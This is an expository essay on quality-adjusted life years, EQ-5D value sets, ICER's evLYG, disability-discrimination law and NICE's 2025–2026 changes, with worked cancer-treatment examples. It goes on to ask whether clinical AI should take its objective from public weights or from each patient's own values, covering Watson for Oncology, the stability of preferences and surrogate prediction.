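The methods can give different weights for the same state. People who dislike gambling with their lives accept only small risks in the standard gamble, which raises the weight. People who care less about distant years give them up more readily in the time trade-off, which lowers it. A few people refuse to give up any time and so assign a weight of 1 to plainly bad states. These differences could matter in the cancer case. If respondents valued A's 14 months at 7.8 healthy months instead of 7, a difference of about three and a half weeks, the recommendation would change from B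 to A.

Interviewing every patient this way would take too long, so analysts normally use a questionnaire. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which recommends which treatments the National Health Service (NHS) in England should fund, prefers one called the EQ-5D. It asks patients about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version offers three levels for each, from no problems to extreme problems, which allows 3⁵ = 243 combinations. The newer version offers five levels, which allows 5⁵ = 3,125.

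A formula that economists call a value set then turns each combination into a weight. In the UK value set for the three-level version, any departure from full health lowers the weight by 0.081. Some problems with usual activities subtract another 0.036 and moderate pain subtracts 0.123, so a patient with both and no other problems has a weight of 1 − 0.081 − 0.036 − 0.123 = 0.76. If her pain becomes extreme, the deduction for pain rises to 0.386, and a further 0.269 is subtracted because one of her answers is at the worst level. Her weight falls to about 0.23. This last deduction applies to 211 of the 243 states (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026, *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*). The worst state has a weight of −0.594, which means that respondents judged it worse than being dead.

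The deductions come from a survey of the general public, so patients report their health but other people decide how bad it is. The usual justification is that the public pays for the health service and any member of it might need treatment. But members of the public disagree, and the way analysts combine their answers affects the result. Jakubczyk (2022) argues in *What if 0 is not equal to 0?* that value sets give unjustifiably large influence to people who care more about quality of life than length. Suppose two respondents value a severe state at 0.9, while a third thinks it much worse than death and values it at −0.6. The average is 0.4, although two of the three would give up no more than a tenth of their lives to avoid the state.

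### Why put them on one scale

The strongest reason for using QALYs is that health budgets are limited. If a payer spends £1 million on a drug that costs £100,000 per QALY, patients gain 10 QALYs. If the same money would have bought treatments at £25,000 per QALY, other patients lose 40. The payer also has to choose between treatments such as a cancer drug that adds four months of life and a migraine drug that adds no time but prevents a great deal of pain, and it cannot compare them without a common unit.

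The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a non-profit organization in Boston that assesses whether drugs are worth their price, applies this argument to the United States. According to ICER's *Cost-Effectiveness, the QALY, and the evLYG*, abandoning such analysis would let drug makers charge what they like. Insurers would respond by restricting access, and patients with disabilities, who often need more care, would be among those harmed. ICER also stresses that a treatment should get less credit if it makes patients feel worse, an effect that survival figures alone would not show.

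A second argument is that people who refuse to state a weight still use one. An oncologist who recommends C over A acts as though a month under A were worth less than about 0.49 of a healthy month (6.8 ÷ 14), though she may never have thought of it in those terms. If she wrote the number down, her patient could say that it was too low, and a colleague could ask where it came from. That is an advantage over an unstated rule, but it doesn't show that her number is right, and some people would deny that she is trading months against comfort at a constant rate at all.

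Both arguments suit some decisions better than others. ICER distinguishes the clinician, who helps an individual decide, from cost-effectiveness analysis, which concerns populations of patients. If treatments A, B and C cost the same, the choice between them may not affect the budget. The only remaining reason to use the public's weights is then that they are explicit, but the patient's own weights could be explicit too.

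### The disability objection

The most persistent objection to the QALY is that it assigns less value to saving a disabled person's life. Suppose a drug gives two people ten more years each. One has a quality weight of 0.9. The other has a long-standing disability, which the drug does not affect, and a quality weight of 0.6. The first gains 9 QALYs and the second gains 6. A payer willing to spend $100,000 per QALY would spend up to $900,000 on the first person and $600,000 on the second, although both may want equally to go on living.

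Critics object first that the weights are wrong, because members of the public who have never lived with a disability tend to rate it as worse than people who have. The US National Council on Disability takes a similar position. O'Day and Mezzio, in *Demystifying ICER's Equal Value of Life Years Gained Metric*, quote its view that QALYs rest on the false premise that life with a disability is inherently worse. Critics also object that, even if every weight were accurate, a person's claim to have her life saved is no weaker because her health is poor.

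Correcting the weights would help with the first part, but raising them would reduce the value assigned to treating disability. At a weight of 0.6, a treatment that raised the disabled person to 0.9 for ten years would add 3 QALYs. If researchers found that her weight should have been 0.8, extending her life by ten years would add 8 QALYs instead of 6, but the treatment would add only 1. Because a higher weight increases the value of extending life with a condition and reduces the value of relieving it, no single weight can give full credit for both.

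Defenders of the QALY reply that payers normally use it to decide on a drug for everyone with a given disease, disabled or not, rather than to choose between two people. ICER has drafted model legislation that would require this by forbidding states to use cost per QALY to single out groups for whom a treatment is less cost-effective because they are severely ill, old or already disabled. ISPOR, the professional society for health economics, reported in *New Study Sheds Light on QALY and Disability Debate* (September 2026) that research in its journal *Value in Health* found no evidence that using QALYs inherently disadvantages people with disabilities. That finding concerns the effects of using QALYs, so it will not answer people who object on principle to the gap between 9 and 6, which follows from how QALYs are calculated.

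The disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which the World Health Organization and others use to compare the burden of disease across countries, has the same problem. It counts health lost instead of health gained. Analysts multiply the years people live in poor health by a disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for death, and add the years people lose by dying early. If the disability weight is 1 minus the quality weight, the cancer patient's loss is smallest with B, just as her QALYs are highest. Suppose she would otherwise have lived another *L* months. With B she loses (*L* − 11) + 11 × 0.30, or *L* − 7.7 months, compared with *L* − 7.0 for A and *L* − 6.8 for C. In practice, the disability weights come from separate surveys, so the two measures do not always agree.

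### Equal credit for added life

ICER introduced another measure, the equal value of life years gained (evLYG), in December 2018 to answer the disability objection. Its plain-language guide, ICER (2024), explains that the measure applies the same quality weight to all the time that a treatment adds, whatever the patient's age, disability or illness. O'Day and Mezzio give this weight as 0.851, which ICER takes from the average for the healthy US population after adjusting for age and sex. Improvements in quality during the time the patient would have lived anyway still count as they do in a QALY. The gain from a new treatment is therefore:

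evLYG = (time she would have lived anyway × change in quality weight) + (added time × 0.851)

In the earlier example, the disabled and the non-disabled person would each gain 8.51 for their ten years.

To apply this to the cancer patient, an analyst needs a treatment to compare the others with. If there are several, ICER's method uses the one with the shortest survival, which here is C. For A the gain is 8 × (0.50 − 0.85) + 6 × 0.851, or −2.8 + 5.1. The analyst can get the same result by starting from the QALYs and topping up the added months to 0.851:

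| Treatment | Quality-adjusted months | Months added beyond C | Top-up | Total | Gain over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | 6 | 6 × (0.851 − 0.50) = 2.1 | 9.1 | 2.3 |
| B | 7.7 | 3 | 3 × (0.851 − 0.70) = 0.5 | 8.2 | 1.4 |
| C | 6.8 | 0 | 0 | 6.8 | 0 |

The choice changes from B to A, even though the patient's months under A are no better than before. Her last six months will still be at 0.50, but the measure counts them at 0.851 because it would be unfair to count them at less than somebody else's. This is a sensible way to avoid penalizing her when she competes with healthier people for funds. It makes much less sense when she is choosing her own treatment, because no one else's claim is at stake and the difference between 0.50 and 0.851 is the discomfort she wants to avoid.

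The evLYG has had a modest effect in ICER's own work. O'Day and Mezzio looked at the first six assessments that used it and found virtually no difference from the QALY in three of them, including one on acute migraine, where the treatments did not extend life. The largest difference was for sickle cell disease, where the cost per unit of health gained fell by about half, but the drugs were so expensive that the conclusion stayed the same. Campbell, Whittington and Pearson (2023), who all worked at ICER, calculated in *An Alternative Measure of Health for Value Assessment* that a threshold of $84,000 per evLYG would be about as strict as $100,000 per QALY. Under ICER's (2025) rules for its economic models, analysts report both the cost per QALY and the cost per evLYG as primary results.

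Critics object to the measure for several reasons. The Partnership to Improve Patient Care, an American patient group that also opposes the QALY, argues in *Equal Value of Life Years Gained (evLYG)* that the measure does not count improvements in quality during added life. Suppose a new drug eased the cancer patient's symptoms in the last six months of treatment A, raising the weight of those months from 0.50 to 0.70. She would gain 1.2 quality-adjusted months, but her evLYG would stay at 2.3.

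*A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* (Lakdawalla and Doctor, 2024) draws on earlier proofs about the principle behind the measure, that added life has equal value for everyone. One proof shows that a ranking of policies that follows this principle can put policy B above policy A even when everyone in the society prefers A. Another shows that a strong version of the principle, together with standard assumptions, leads to maximizing life expectancy with no regard for quality, an objective that a designer could set more simply by counting months of life.

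For software, the most damaging objection is probably that the ranking depends on the treatment patients already receive. Paulden and colleagues demonstrated this in a 2024 paper, which ISPOR's *Logical Inconsistencies in the Health Years in Total* summarizes, and it also happens in the cancer case. Suppose B is the standard treatment and a hospital is considering A. The patient would live three months longer on A, so the gain is 11 × (0.50 − 0.70) + 3 × 0.851 = 0.35, and the hospital switches to A. A year later it reviews the decision, with A as the standard treatment and B as the alternative. Because B adds no time, the measure reduces to the QALY, on which B is ahead by 0.7. The hospital therefore switches back to B, and it could keep switching indefinitely without any new evidence about either treatment.

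Paulden and colleagues recommend QALYs with explicit extra weight for groups that deserve priority. This avoids such cycles, although they admit that choosing the weights is not straightforward. Lakdawalla and Doctor prefer generalized risk-adjusted cost-effectiveness (GRACE), in which the value of an improvement depends on how ill the patient is to begin with. Under certain assumptions about people's attitudes to risk, a permanent disability doesn't change the value of extending life in this method. Lakdawalla and Doctor concede that GRACE doesn't avoid discrimination in every case.

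### What American law forbids

Congress has sided with the disability objection for some purposes. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers older people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers or pays for. The Act also bars similar measures that discount the value of a life because of disability. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate the prices of some drugs, but officials may not use evidence in a way that gives added life a lower value when the patient is old, disabled or, like the cancer patient, terminally ill.

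A 2024 federal rule under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act is more likely to affect a hospital that buys clinical software. It bars organizations that receive federal health funds from using a tool that discounts the value of extending life on the basis of disability, if this would deny disabled people equal access to care. Several states challenged the wider set of regulations in court. According to the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund, the judge's final order on 23 September 2026 removed the provisions on living in the community instead of in institutions and left the others in force.

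H.R. 3864, the *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), would extend the Medicare ban to all federal health programmes, including Medicaid, children's health insurance and the federal employees' plan, from 1 January 2027. The ban would bind states and private insurers that run these programmes, and officials could not waive it for experiments. The bill would also forbid any measure that gives less value to extending the lives of elderly or terminally ill people. The evLYG appears to comply with this wording because it was designed to give all added time the same weight, but Lakdawalla and Doctor argue that it can still disadvantage disabled people in some circumstances.

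The bill has made little progress. Congress Docket's *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* lists the last action as referral to two committees on 10 June 2025, the day the bill was introduced. PRIA's *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025*, a legislative tracker's entry, records a second cosponsor in March 2026 and no votes. An earlier House bill against QALYs got through committee. Citeline's *House QALY Bill Overreach Threatens Medicare Price Negotiation Program, Democrats Warn* reported opponents' fears that its wording would also rule out other tools that Medicare needs to negotiate prices. The dispute is older than any of these laws. In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's first list of Medicaid priorities partly on disability grounds.

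### How the numbers changed in England

England has kept the QALY but changed two of the numbers used with it. The first is the threshold, the most that the NHS will normally pay for one QALY. On 1 December 2025, NICE (2025) announced that its range would rise from £20,000 to £30,000 to a new range of £25,000 to £35,000 from April 2026. The new range now applies to new appraisals and those already under way. At £35,000 per QALY, B's advantage of 0.7 quality-adjusted months over A would justify about £2,000 of extra spending on the cancer patient.

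NICE describes the higher threshold as a government decision meant to improve conditions for drug companies in the UK. It did not come from new research into what people think a year of life is worth. NICE already recommended 91% of the medicines it evaluated, about 70 a year, and expected the change to add three to five. It also keeps a much higher range, £100,000 to £300,000, for treatments of ultra-rare diseases.

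NICE does not treat all QALYs alike either. It gives extra weight to QALYs gained from treating severe conditions, based on how many QALYs patients would otherwise lose to their illness. Each QALY gained counts as 1.2 if that loss is between 12 and 18 QALYs, and as 1.7 if it is 18 or more. Patients can also qualify if they would lose a large enough share of the QALYs they would have had without the illness. This is an example of the explicit extra weights that Paulden and colleagues recommend, and it favours some of the people whom critics say the plain QALY neglects.

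The second change affects the quality weights. On 27 August 2026 NICE confirmed that it would adopt a new UK value set for the five-level EQ-5D, according to Lamb's (2026) *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, written for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI). The old weights came from interviews in 1993. NICE says it is replacing them because the population, health care and public awareness of illness have changed, and because researchers have better methods for asking people about their preferences.

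Biz and colleagues tested what the new weights would do to 39 past decisions from 37 NICE appraisals. Using the original economic models, they converted the old weights into new ones and left everything else unchanged. The conversion relied on a survey in which about 50,000 people completed both versions of the questionnaire. Nearly all the weights rose, and the lowest rose most. The average across all possible states went from 0.137 in the old value set to 0.322 in the new one.

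NICE reports the median changes for three groups of medicines:

| Medicines | Decisions | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| For cancer | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| For other conditions, extending life | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| For other conditions, not extending life | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

In the middle group, the cost per QALY fell in 7 of the 11 decisions. The medicines in the last group treat conditions such as migraine, ulcerative colitis, sleep apnoea, psoriasis and hair loss.

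The pattern follows from the arithmetic of the disability objection. Suppose the public used to value a severe state at 0.50 and a milder one at 0.70, and now values them at 0.62 and 0.76. A drug that adds a year in the severe state used to count as 0.50 QALYs and now counts as 0.62. A drug that moves a patient from the severe state to the milder one for a year used to count as 0.20 and now counts as 0.14. Both patients benefit as much as before, but the first drug looks better value and the second looks worse.

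NICE warns against giving too much weight to the 59% increase. The sample was small, and most of these medicines brought very small QALY gains, so a modest price cut could bring the cost per QALY back down. After looking at confidential prices, NICE does not expect a significant loss of access. The ABPI did its own analysis of 71 appraisals and thinks patients could lose access to some medicines or face restrictions. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but its analysis matches NICE's on which treatments gain and which lose.

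If the public's view of A, B and C shifted in the same way, to 0.62, 0.76 and 0.88, A would total 8.7 quality-adjusted months, B 8.4 and C 7.0. The recommendation would change from B to A without any new evidence about cancer.

### What a QALY-maximizing system would inherit

One clear merit of a clinical AI built to maximize QALYs is that critics could find its value judgements. An oncologist who doubted the 0.50 for treatment A could enter 0.60 and see the recommendation change. She could not do that with a system that had learned from her colleagues' past decisions, because their preferences would be spread through the model and she would have no single number to correct.

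The system's trade-offs would also depend on which value set it used. A system finished in July 2026 with the old British value set would make different trade-offs from one with the new set, and the two might produce different recommendations for the same patient. Updating the system would also mean converting patients' old records, which contain answers to the three-level questionnaire. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* refers analysts to a statistical model that converts one version to the other. Biz and colleagues found that the two value sets sometimes rank the same two health states in opposite orders. A system trained to move patients into better states could therefore learn to aim for one state under the old set and the other under the new.

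The disability objection becomes more serious when software applies the measure to individuals. Value sets work mainly by deduction, so a disability that has nothing to do with the cancer lowers the weight of every treatment by roughly the same amount. This costs the longest treatment most, because the deduction applies to every month. Suppose a second patient has the same cancer and a long-standing disability that takes 0.35 off each weight:

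| Treatment | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14 × 0.50 = 7.0 | 14 × 0.15 = 2.1 |
| B | 11 × 0.70 = 7.7 | 11 × 0.35 = 3.9 |
| C | 8 × 0.85 = 6.8 | 8 × 0.50 = 4.0 |

The system would recommend B to the first patient and C to the second, who would die three months earlier because the public rates her quality of life lower. It would do this without being told to treat disabled patients differently and without needing to compare her with anyone else. In the United States, a hospital that relied on such recommendations could well break the 2024 rule.

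Replacing QALYs with evLYG would remove most of this effect but create a technical problem. A reward function has to score each outcome, and while a QALY total can be calculated for any life on its own, an evLYG score requires a comparison with another treatment. A developer could always use a fixed baseline, such as the treatment with the shortest survival, which would stop the hospital in the earlier example from switching back and forth. But she would have to justify that choice, and the system would favour longer survival for everyone, including patients who dread it.

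The developer would also have to decide whether the system should consider cost. If it does, it might advise against B because the money would do more good for someone else, and a patient would probably not expect that from software that appears to be advising her. If it does not, the developer gives up the best argument for using the public's weights.

A patient might do the time trade-off herself and decide that 14 months under A are worth 9 healthy months to her, a weight of 0.64. With the public's weights for B and C, A would then lead by more than a month. A system that used the public's weight of 0.50 for A would still recommend B.

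## The view that each patient's values should set the objective

A patient who thinks 14 months under A are worth 9 healthy months could reasonably ask why the public's opinion of those months should decide her treatment. Some philosophers and bioethicists think a system that advises her should take its objective from what she cares about instead, and that a system that advises someone else may need a different one. A developer who agrees doesn't have to decide whether length or comfort matters more, but does have to find out what each patient values, turn it into something a program can use, and plan for patients who don't know or cannot say.

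### Values and requests

Mathison and Davis's *Value Promotion as a Goal of Medicine* gives this view a philosophical basis by arguing that promoting a patient's values is one goal of medicine, perhaps among several. By values they mean the deeply held beliefs, attitudes and projects on which a person builds a life. Promoting these values doesn't always mean granting a patient's requests, because a request can rest on a mistake or frustrate what the patient cares about. Their examples include a patient in severe but temporary pain who asks for a lethal dose of morphine, and a patient who wants his tonsils out to cure his astigmatism. A doctor can refuse both requests and still promote the patients' values. She may also press a patient to reconsider if refusing treatment would make it harder for him to pursue what matters to him. Mathison and Davis accept that this is mildly paternalistic,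 but they don't claim that it entitles her to override his refusal.

Their argument starts from practices that most people already accept as medicine. If healing and the patient's best interests cannot explain why a procedure is acceptable, but the patient's values can, then values belong on the list of medicine's goals. A vasectomy for family planning heals nothing, and nobody can say whether it is in a man's best interests without asking whether he wants more children. Someone who gives a kidney to a stranger takes a surgical risk with no benefit to her own health. Mathison and Davis argue that the recipient's recovery does not make donation a form of healing, because by that standard helping a patient to die would also count as healing if he was an organ donor. Their other examples include cosmetic surgery and the repair of a baseball pitcher's torn elbow ligament, an operation he could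 usually avoid by giving up pitching. They need only some of these examples to work, so a reader who disapproves of cosmetic surgery can still be persuaded by kidney donation.

A clinical AI system that scored only the health of the person it was advising would advise every living kidney donor to refuse.

Kass's worry about the doctor as a scalpel for hire applies to this view. Mathison and Davis answer that doctors would serve patients' values rather than their demands, would act only within their medical expertise, and could still be barred from a procedure by considerations such as justice. They say they would not mind the title "value-promoters for hire". They also accept that a surgeon may remove a healthy leg from someone who has never felt it was his, if his wish is autonomous and sincere. They suggest the patient might first have to see a psychiatrist and show that the wish is stable.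 Many readers will think this goes too far. That objection makes little difference to the cancer patient, since A, B and C are all ordinary medicine.

A developer needs a stronger conclusion than the one Mathison and Davis defend. Even if promoting patients' values is *a* goal of medicine, it may not take priority when it conflicts with another. But they do criticize the usual process, in which the doctor decides which treatment is clinically indicated and recommends it, and only then does the patient accept it, pick an alternative or refuse. The patient's values limit what the doctor may do but have little influence on what the doctor proposes.

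Hirmiz (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, builds on their account to judge clinical AI. She derives five duties that clinicians must fulfil to promote patients' values, including compassion and respect for autonomy. She argues that AI's limited ability to fulfil these duties is a reason to use it to assist clinicians rather than replace them. Her argument doesn't settle how an AI assistant should rank treatments.

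### Watson for Oncology

IBM built the usual order into Watson for Oncology, a program that ranked treatments for cancer patients. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center trained it. It extracted clinical details from a patient's record, searched more than 300 journals and 200 textbooks, and sorted the treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). It ranked them by disease-free survival, the time patients live without signs of the disease. Doctors could look up side effects, but a patient's feelings about them didn't change the ranking.

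The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall objected that Watson ranked treatments for everyone by a single value, which she took to be longer life. She also thought that nothing in the program encouraged doctors and patients to notice that a value was involved, so they might believe the computer had simply worked out the right answer. Patients could still discuss their priorities, but only in response to a finished list. She called for value-flexible AI, whose recommendations would change with each patient's goals. Her argument doesn't depend on Watson being good at oncology, and Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the health news site STAT, reported that the product had fallen far short of what IBM promised.

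Di Nucci's *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* raised three problems with McDougall's argument. The first was that she made Watson sound more threatening by calling it AI when it was only machine learning. This is the least important of the three, since a machine-learning program can rank treatments by the wrong value as easily as any other kind. Another was that software with a great deal of data can account for differences between patients better than an overworked oncologist can. McDougall could agree, because this is an argument for building the kind of system she wants. McDougall (2019) replied in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* that she had described opportunities as well as risks.

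Their real disagreement is over the third problem. Di Nucci distinguishes giving evidence-based advice from making a decision, and thinks patients have to be involved only in the decision. He even worries that including their point of view in the calculation could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. But Watson ranked the treatments, which already involves a value. His objection would be a good one if Watson had only reported what each treatment was likely to do. His concern about opacity is more useful to developers, who can address it by keeping the predictions separate from the values. The patient would see the survival and quality-of-life estimates first, and then a ranking with the weights that produced it.

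Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, made the dispute easier to test. They distinguish decisional autonomy, which might be affected by how Watson presents its results, from practical autonomy, which might depend on how Watson produces its knowledge. For instance, if researchers have rarely studied the outcome a patient cares about, she will find it hard to act on her priorities however clearly Watson presents its results. Debrabander and Mertes propose estimating a system's effect on autonomy by measuring value-congruence, which is whether people end up with the option that fits what they said mattered to them. Researchers already use this measure for patient decision aids.

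McDougall's argument extends to diagnosis, because the threshold at which software recommends action depends on benefits and harms that patients weigh differently. Suppose a program estimates from their mammograms that two women each have a 10% chance of cancer. The first thinks the benefit of catching a cancer is 19 times the harm of a needless biopsy, so her threshold is 5% and the program should recall her. The second thinks the benefit is four times the harm, perhaps because she dreads treatment for a tumour that would never have troubled her, so her threshold is 20% and the program should not recall her. If the manufacturer sets one threshold for every patient, the program will make the wrong recommendation for one of these women. The manufacturer could instead have the program show the probability and let each woman and her doctor choose the threshold, or use a questionnaire about risk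 like the ones financial advisers give to investors. It would still need a default for patients who have no opinion.

### From goals to a ranking

A value-flexible system would first need the cancer patient to say what she wants. The easiest way for her to do that is in ordinary language, and *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested four language models by adding sentences of this kind to clinical cases. But if she says only that quality of life matters more to her than length of life, that isn't enough to choose between B and C, because the choice depends on how much more it matters.

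It could therefore ask how many months of life she would give up to raise her quality of life by 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1, after describing in everyday terms what such a difference would mean. (The standard gamble and the time trade-off are other ways to get a number from her.) If her answer is *m* months, the system can use it as a trade-off weight and score each treatment as

score = months of survival + 10 × *m* × quality weight

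This gives 14 + 5*m* for A, 11 + 7*m* for B and 8 + 8.5*m* for C.

| Months she would give up for 0.1 | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0 | 18.0 | 16.5 | A, B, C |
| 1.75 | 22.8 | 23.3 | 22.9 | B, C, A |
| 2.5 | 26.5 | 28.5 | 29.3 | C, B, A |

The system can also work out where the recommendation changes. A is best if she would give up less than 1.5 months, B if she would give up between 1.5 and 2, and C if she would give up more than 2. Her oncologist may find these turning points more useful than the scores, because they reduce a vague discussion about priorities to the question of how many months she would give up. They also show that B is best only within a range of half a month, and few people could state their preferences that exactly.

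The formula contains a value judgement. Because it adds quality to months, a 0.1 gain in quality is worth the same number of months whether the patient will enjoy it for eight months or fourteen. The QALY multiplies the two, so a gain counts for more the longer it lasts. A developer who wants the patient's values to decide everything still has to choose between these rules, unless the system also asks her to choose.

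Some goals don't fit either rule. If she most wants to attend a wedding in ten months, the system needs the probability that she will be alive then, which an average survival time does not provide. If her risk of dying were the same every month, that probability would be about 49% with A, 40% with B and 29% with C. A's advantage over B would be about nine percentage points, which is smaller than she might expect from three extra months of average survival. Her goal therefore changes both what the system should predict and how much weight it gives the result.

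There is some evidence that explicit weights help patients. *Clarifying Values*, a systematic review and meta-analysis of methods that help patients work out what matters to them, found that multicriteria decision analysis led to decisions that matched patients' values better than other methods did. In this method, people weight each criterion and a formula combines the weights, much as in the example above. The methods did not differ in how conflicted patients felt about their decisions, and results varied a good deal across the pooled studies. Some of the advantage may come from how researchers measure success. A patient who follows a score calculated from her own stated weights will nearly always make a choice that matches them, even if she stated them carelessly.

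### How long a preference lasts

A system that asks the cancer patient once, at diagnosis, may be working from an answer she no longer agrees with. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 studies in which researchers asked 5,711 patients at least twice about their goals or about treatments such as resuscitation. In 10 of the studies, at least half the patients changed their answers. Earlier reviews found preferences fairly stable, but they relied on studies in which patients answered only twice, a short time apart. Among the 15 better-quality studies, the share of patients who changed their answers was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional round of questions.

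This doesn't mean that half of all seriously ill patients reverse their goals. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if she changed even once, so asking more often was bound to find more change, including changes caused by careless answers or brief moods. They also used the highest estimate when a study gave several. But a few studies counted patients who dropped out as stable, which would hide some real changes.

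Which preferences change matters more for the choice between A, B and C. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and asked them to rate the importance of six aims. Comfort was the most stable, with 86% giving it consistent ratings, and four of the other aims were stable for at least 80%. Extending life was stable for only 61%. The share who rated it important fell from 43% to 32%, then rose to 39%. The study was small (82 people at the start and 64 later), but the least stable rating was for the aim that would decide between A and C. In the example, if a patient's answer moves from 1.4 months to 2.1, the recommendation for her changes from A to C.

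Murali and colleagues linked changes in patients' preferences to their health, their emotions and how well they understood their prognosis. In one study, patients with heart failure who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards preferring aggressive care. In another, patients with advanced cancer who felt hopeless were more likely to move towards prioritising quality of life. A system shouldn't treat these changes like considered changes of mind. It would do better to explain the prognosis again, or alert a clinician to the patient's distress, before recalculating the ranking.

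Murali and colleagues found no clear evidence that advance care planning, in which patients discuss and record their wishes for future treatment, made those wishes more stable. They recommend using it to prepare patients and families to make decisions when the time comes, instead of relying on what patients once wrote down. Software should therefore ask patients about their wishes again after a hospital admission or a bad scan, and show the doctor the date of the last answer.

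### Whether care matched the patient's goals

Hospitals and researchers use the term "goal-concordant care" for care that matches what a patient has said matters most. It is a plausible measure for grading a value-flexible system. Researchers usually measure it by asking patients what they want and comparing their answers with the treatments or orders in their records. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study at several hospitals in which patients' stated preferences for end-of-life care agreed with the documented orders only 30.2% of the time, so a system that learned patients' wishes from such orders would get most of them wrong.

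However, not every mismatch is a failure of care. *Design of, and enrollment in, the palliative care communication research initiative*, which describes a study of patients with advanced cancer, explains that people are far more likely to move from aggressive treatment towards comfort than the other way. Suppose the cancer patient tells a researcher in January that she wants A, but by April she asks for comfort-oriented care instead and gets it. A study that compares her care with her January answer will count it as discordant. Because most changes go in this direction, such a study will tend to underestimate how often patients wanted comfort-oriented care.

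A hospital that graded its system this way would reward it for holding her to the answer she gave in January. Using her latest answer would be better, but many patients are too ill to answer near the end of life, so the hospital would have to rely on an old statement or someone else's opinion.

### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

When an adult can no longer make medical decisions, a relative or other surrogate usually makes them for her. In many countries the surrogate must follow what ethicists call substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this into a factual question (what the patient would choose in these circumstances if she were able to) and a moral claim (that this is the right choice). The factual question may have no answer for a young child, who has not yet formed values about length and quality of life.

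To test how well surrogates predict which treatments adult patients would want, researchers ask a patient what she would choose in hypothetical scenarios and separately ask her surrogate to guess her answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes an analysis of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive. According to a review cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*, surrogates guess right about 68% of the time, and those chosen by patients did no better than next of kin assigned by law.

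*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* goes further and describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance. Surrogates who are right 68% of the time do better than a coin toss on yes-or-no questions, but a coin toss is a poor comparison when most patients want the same thing. In one scenario in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients imagined having a stroke and chose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. Surrogates predicted 96% of their answers correctly. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed that the patient wanted it would have been right more often.

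Statisticians allow for this with a measure called kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each group gave its usual mix of answers. In the stroke scenario, *p*ₒ is 0.96 and *p*ₑ is about 0.951, so kappa is only 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the worst of the four scenarios, kappa is −0.02. This evidence suggests that surrogates are not very good at recognizing the patients who want something unusual, who are also the ones who most need an individual prediction.

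*I Wish I Knew* reports that discussing a patient's wishes beforehand may make surrogates less likely to answer "don't know" without making them more accurate. However, surrogates' median accuracy was 71% in the studies collected in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, and in one of those studies, from 1994, prior discussion was associated with substantially higher accuracy.

Relatives' errors could also bias a system in one direction. In *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients*, 51.5% of family members chose prolonging life as a priority, compared with 37.2% of patients. More patients than relatives cared about remaining independent (88.1% against 65.1%) and about not being a burden (75.2% against 58.6%). A system that took its trade-off weights from relatives like these would recommend A more often than the patients would choose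 it. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely put aside their own.

Some researchers have therefore proposed that software should make the prediction. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the best-known proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler, who suggested in 2014 that researchers survey large numbers of people about hypothetical treatments and relate their answers to age, sex, religion and other characteristics. A hospital could then estimate what an unconscious patient with the same characteristics would want. According to *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, the main complaint is that such an estimate threatens the patient's autonomy because it relies on the preferences of people who resemble her rather than on her own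 values.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a design meant to answer that complaint. They would fine-tune a language model on material by or about the individual patient to make a personalized patient preference predictor, or P4. They had not finished their own prototype, but they cite one that other researchers built with somewhat different methods and described in *NEJM AI*. Its average accuracy was up to 70.6%, about the same as surrogates'. Its developers included Starke and Jox, who had earlier doubted that anyone could build a P4 soon. Earp and colleagues also cite a language model that used interviews to predict people's general attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy.

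The stroke example is a reason to be careful with the 70.6% figure. The figure alone doesn't show how much better the prototype was than always guessing the most common answer. Better models may well raise it, but their predictions will still be hard to check. If doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody can ask her whether that was what she wanted, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed her mind. Earp and colleagues accept this difficulty, which every method of prediction shares, and propose comparing surrogates and software on hypothetical scenarios. That is a fair way to decide which predictor to prefer, but a healthy woman's answer to a hypothetical question may be a poor guide to what she would want when she is dying.

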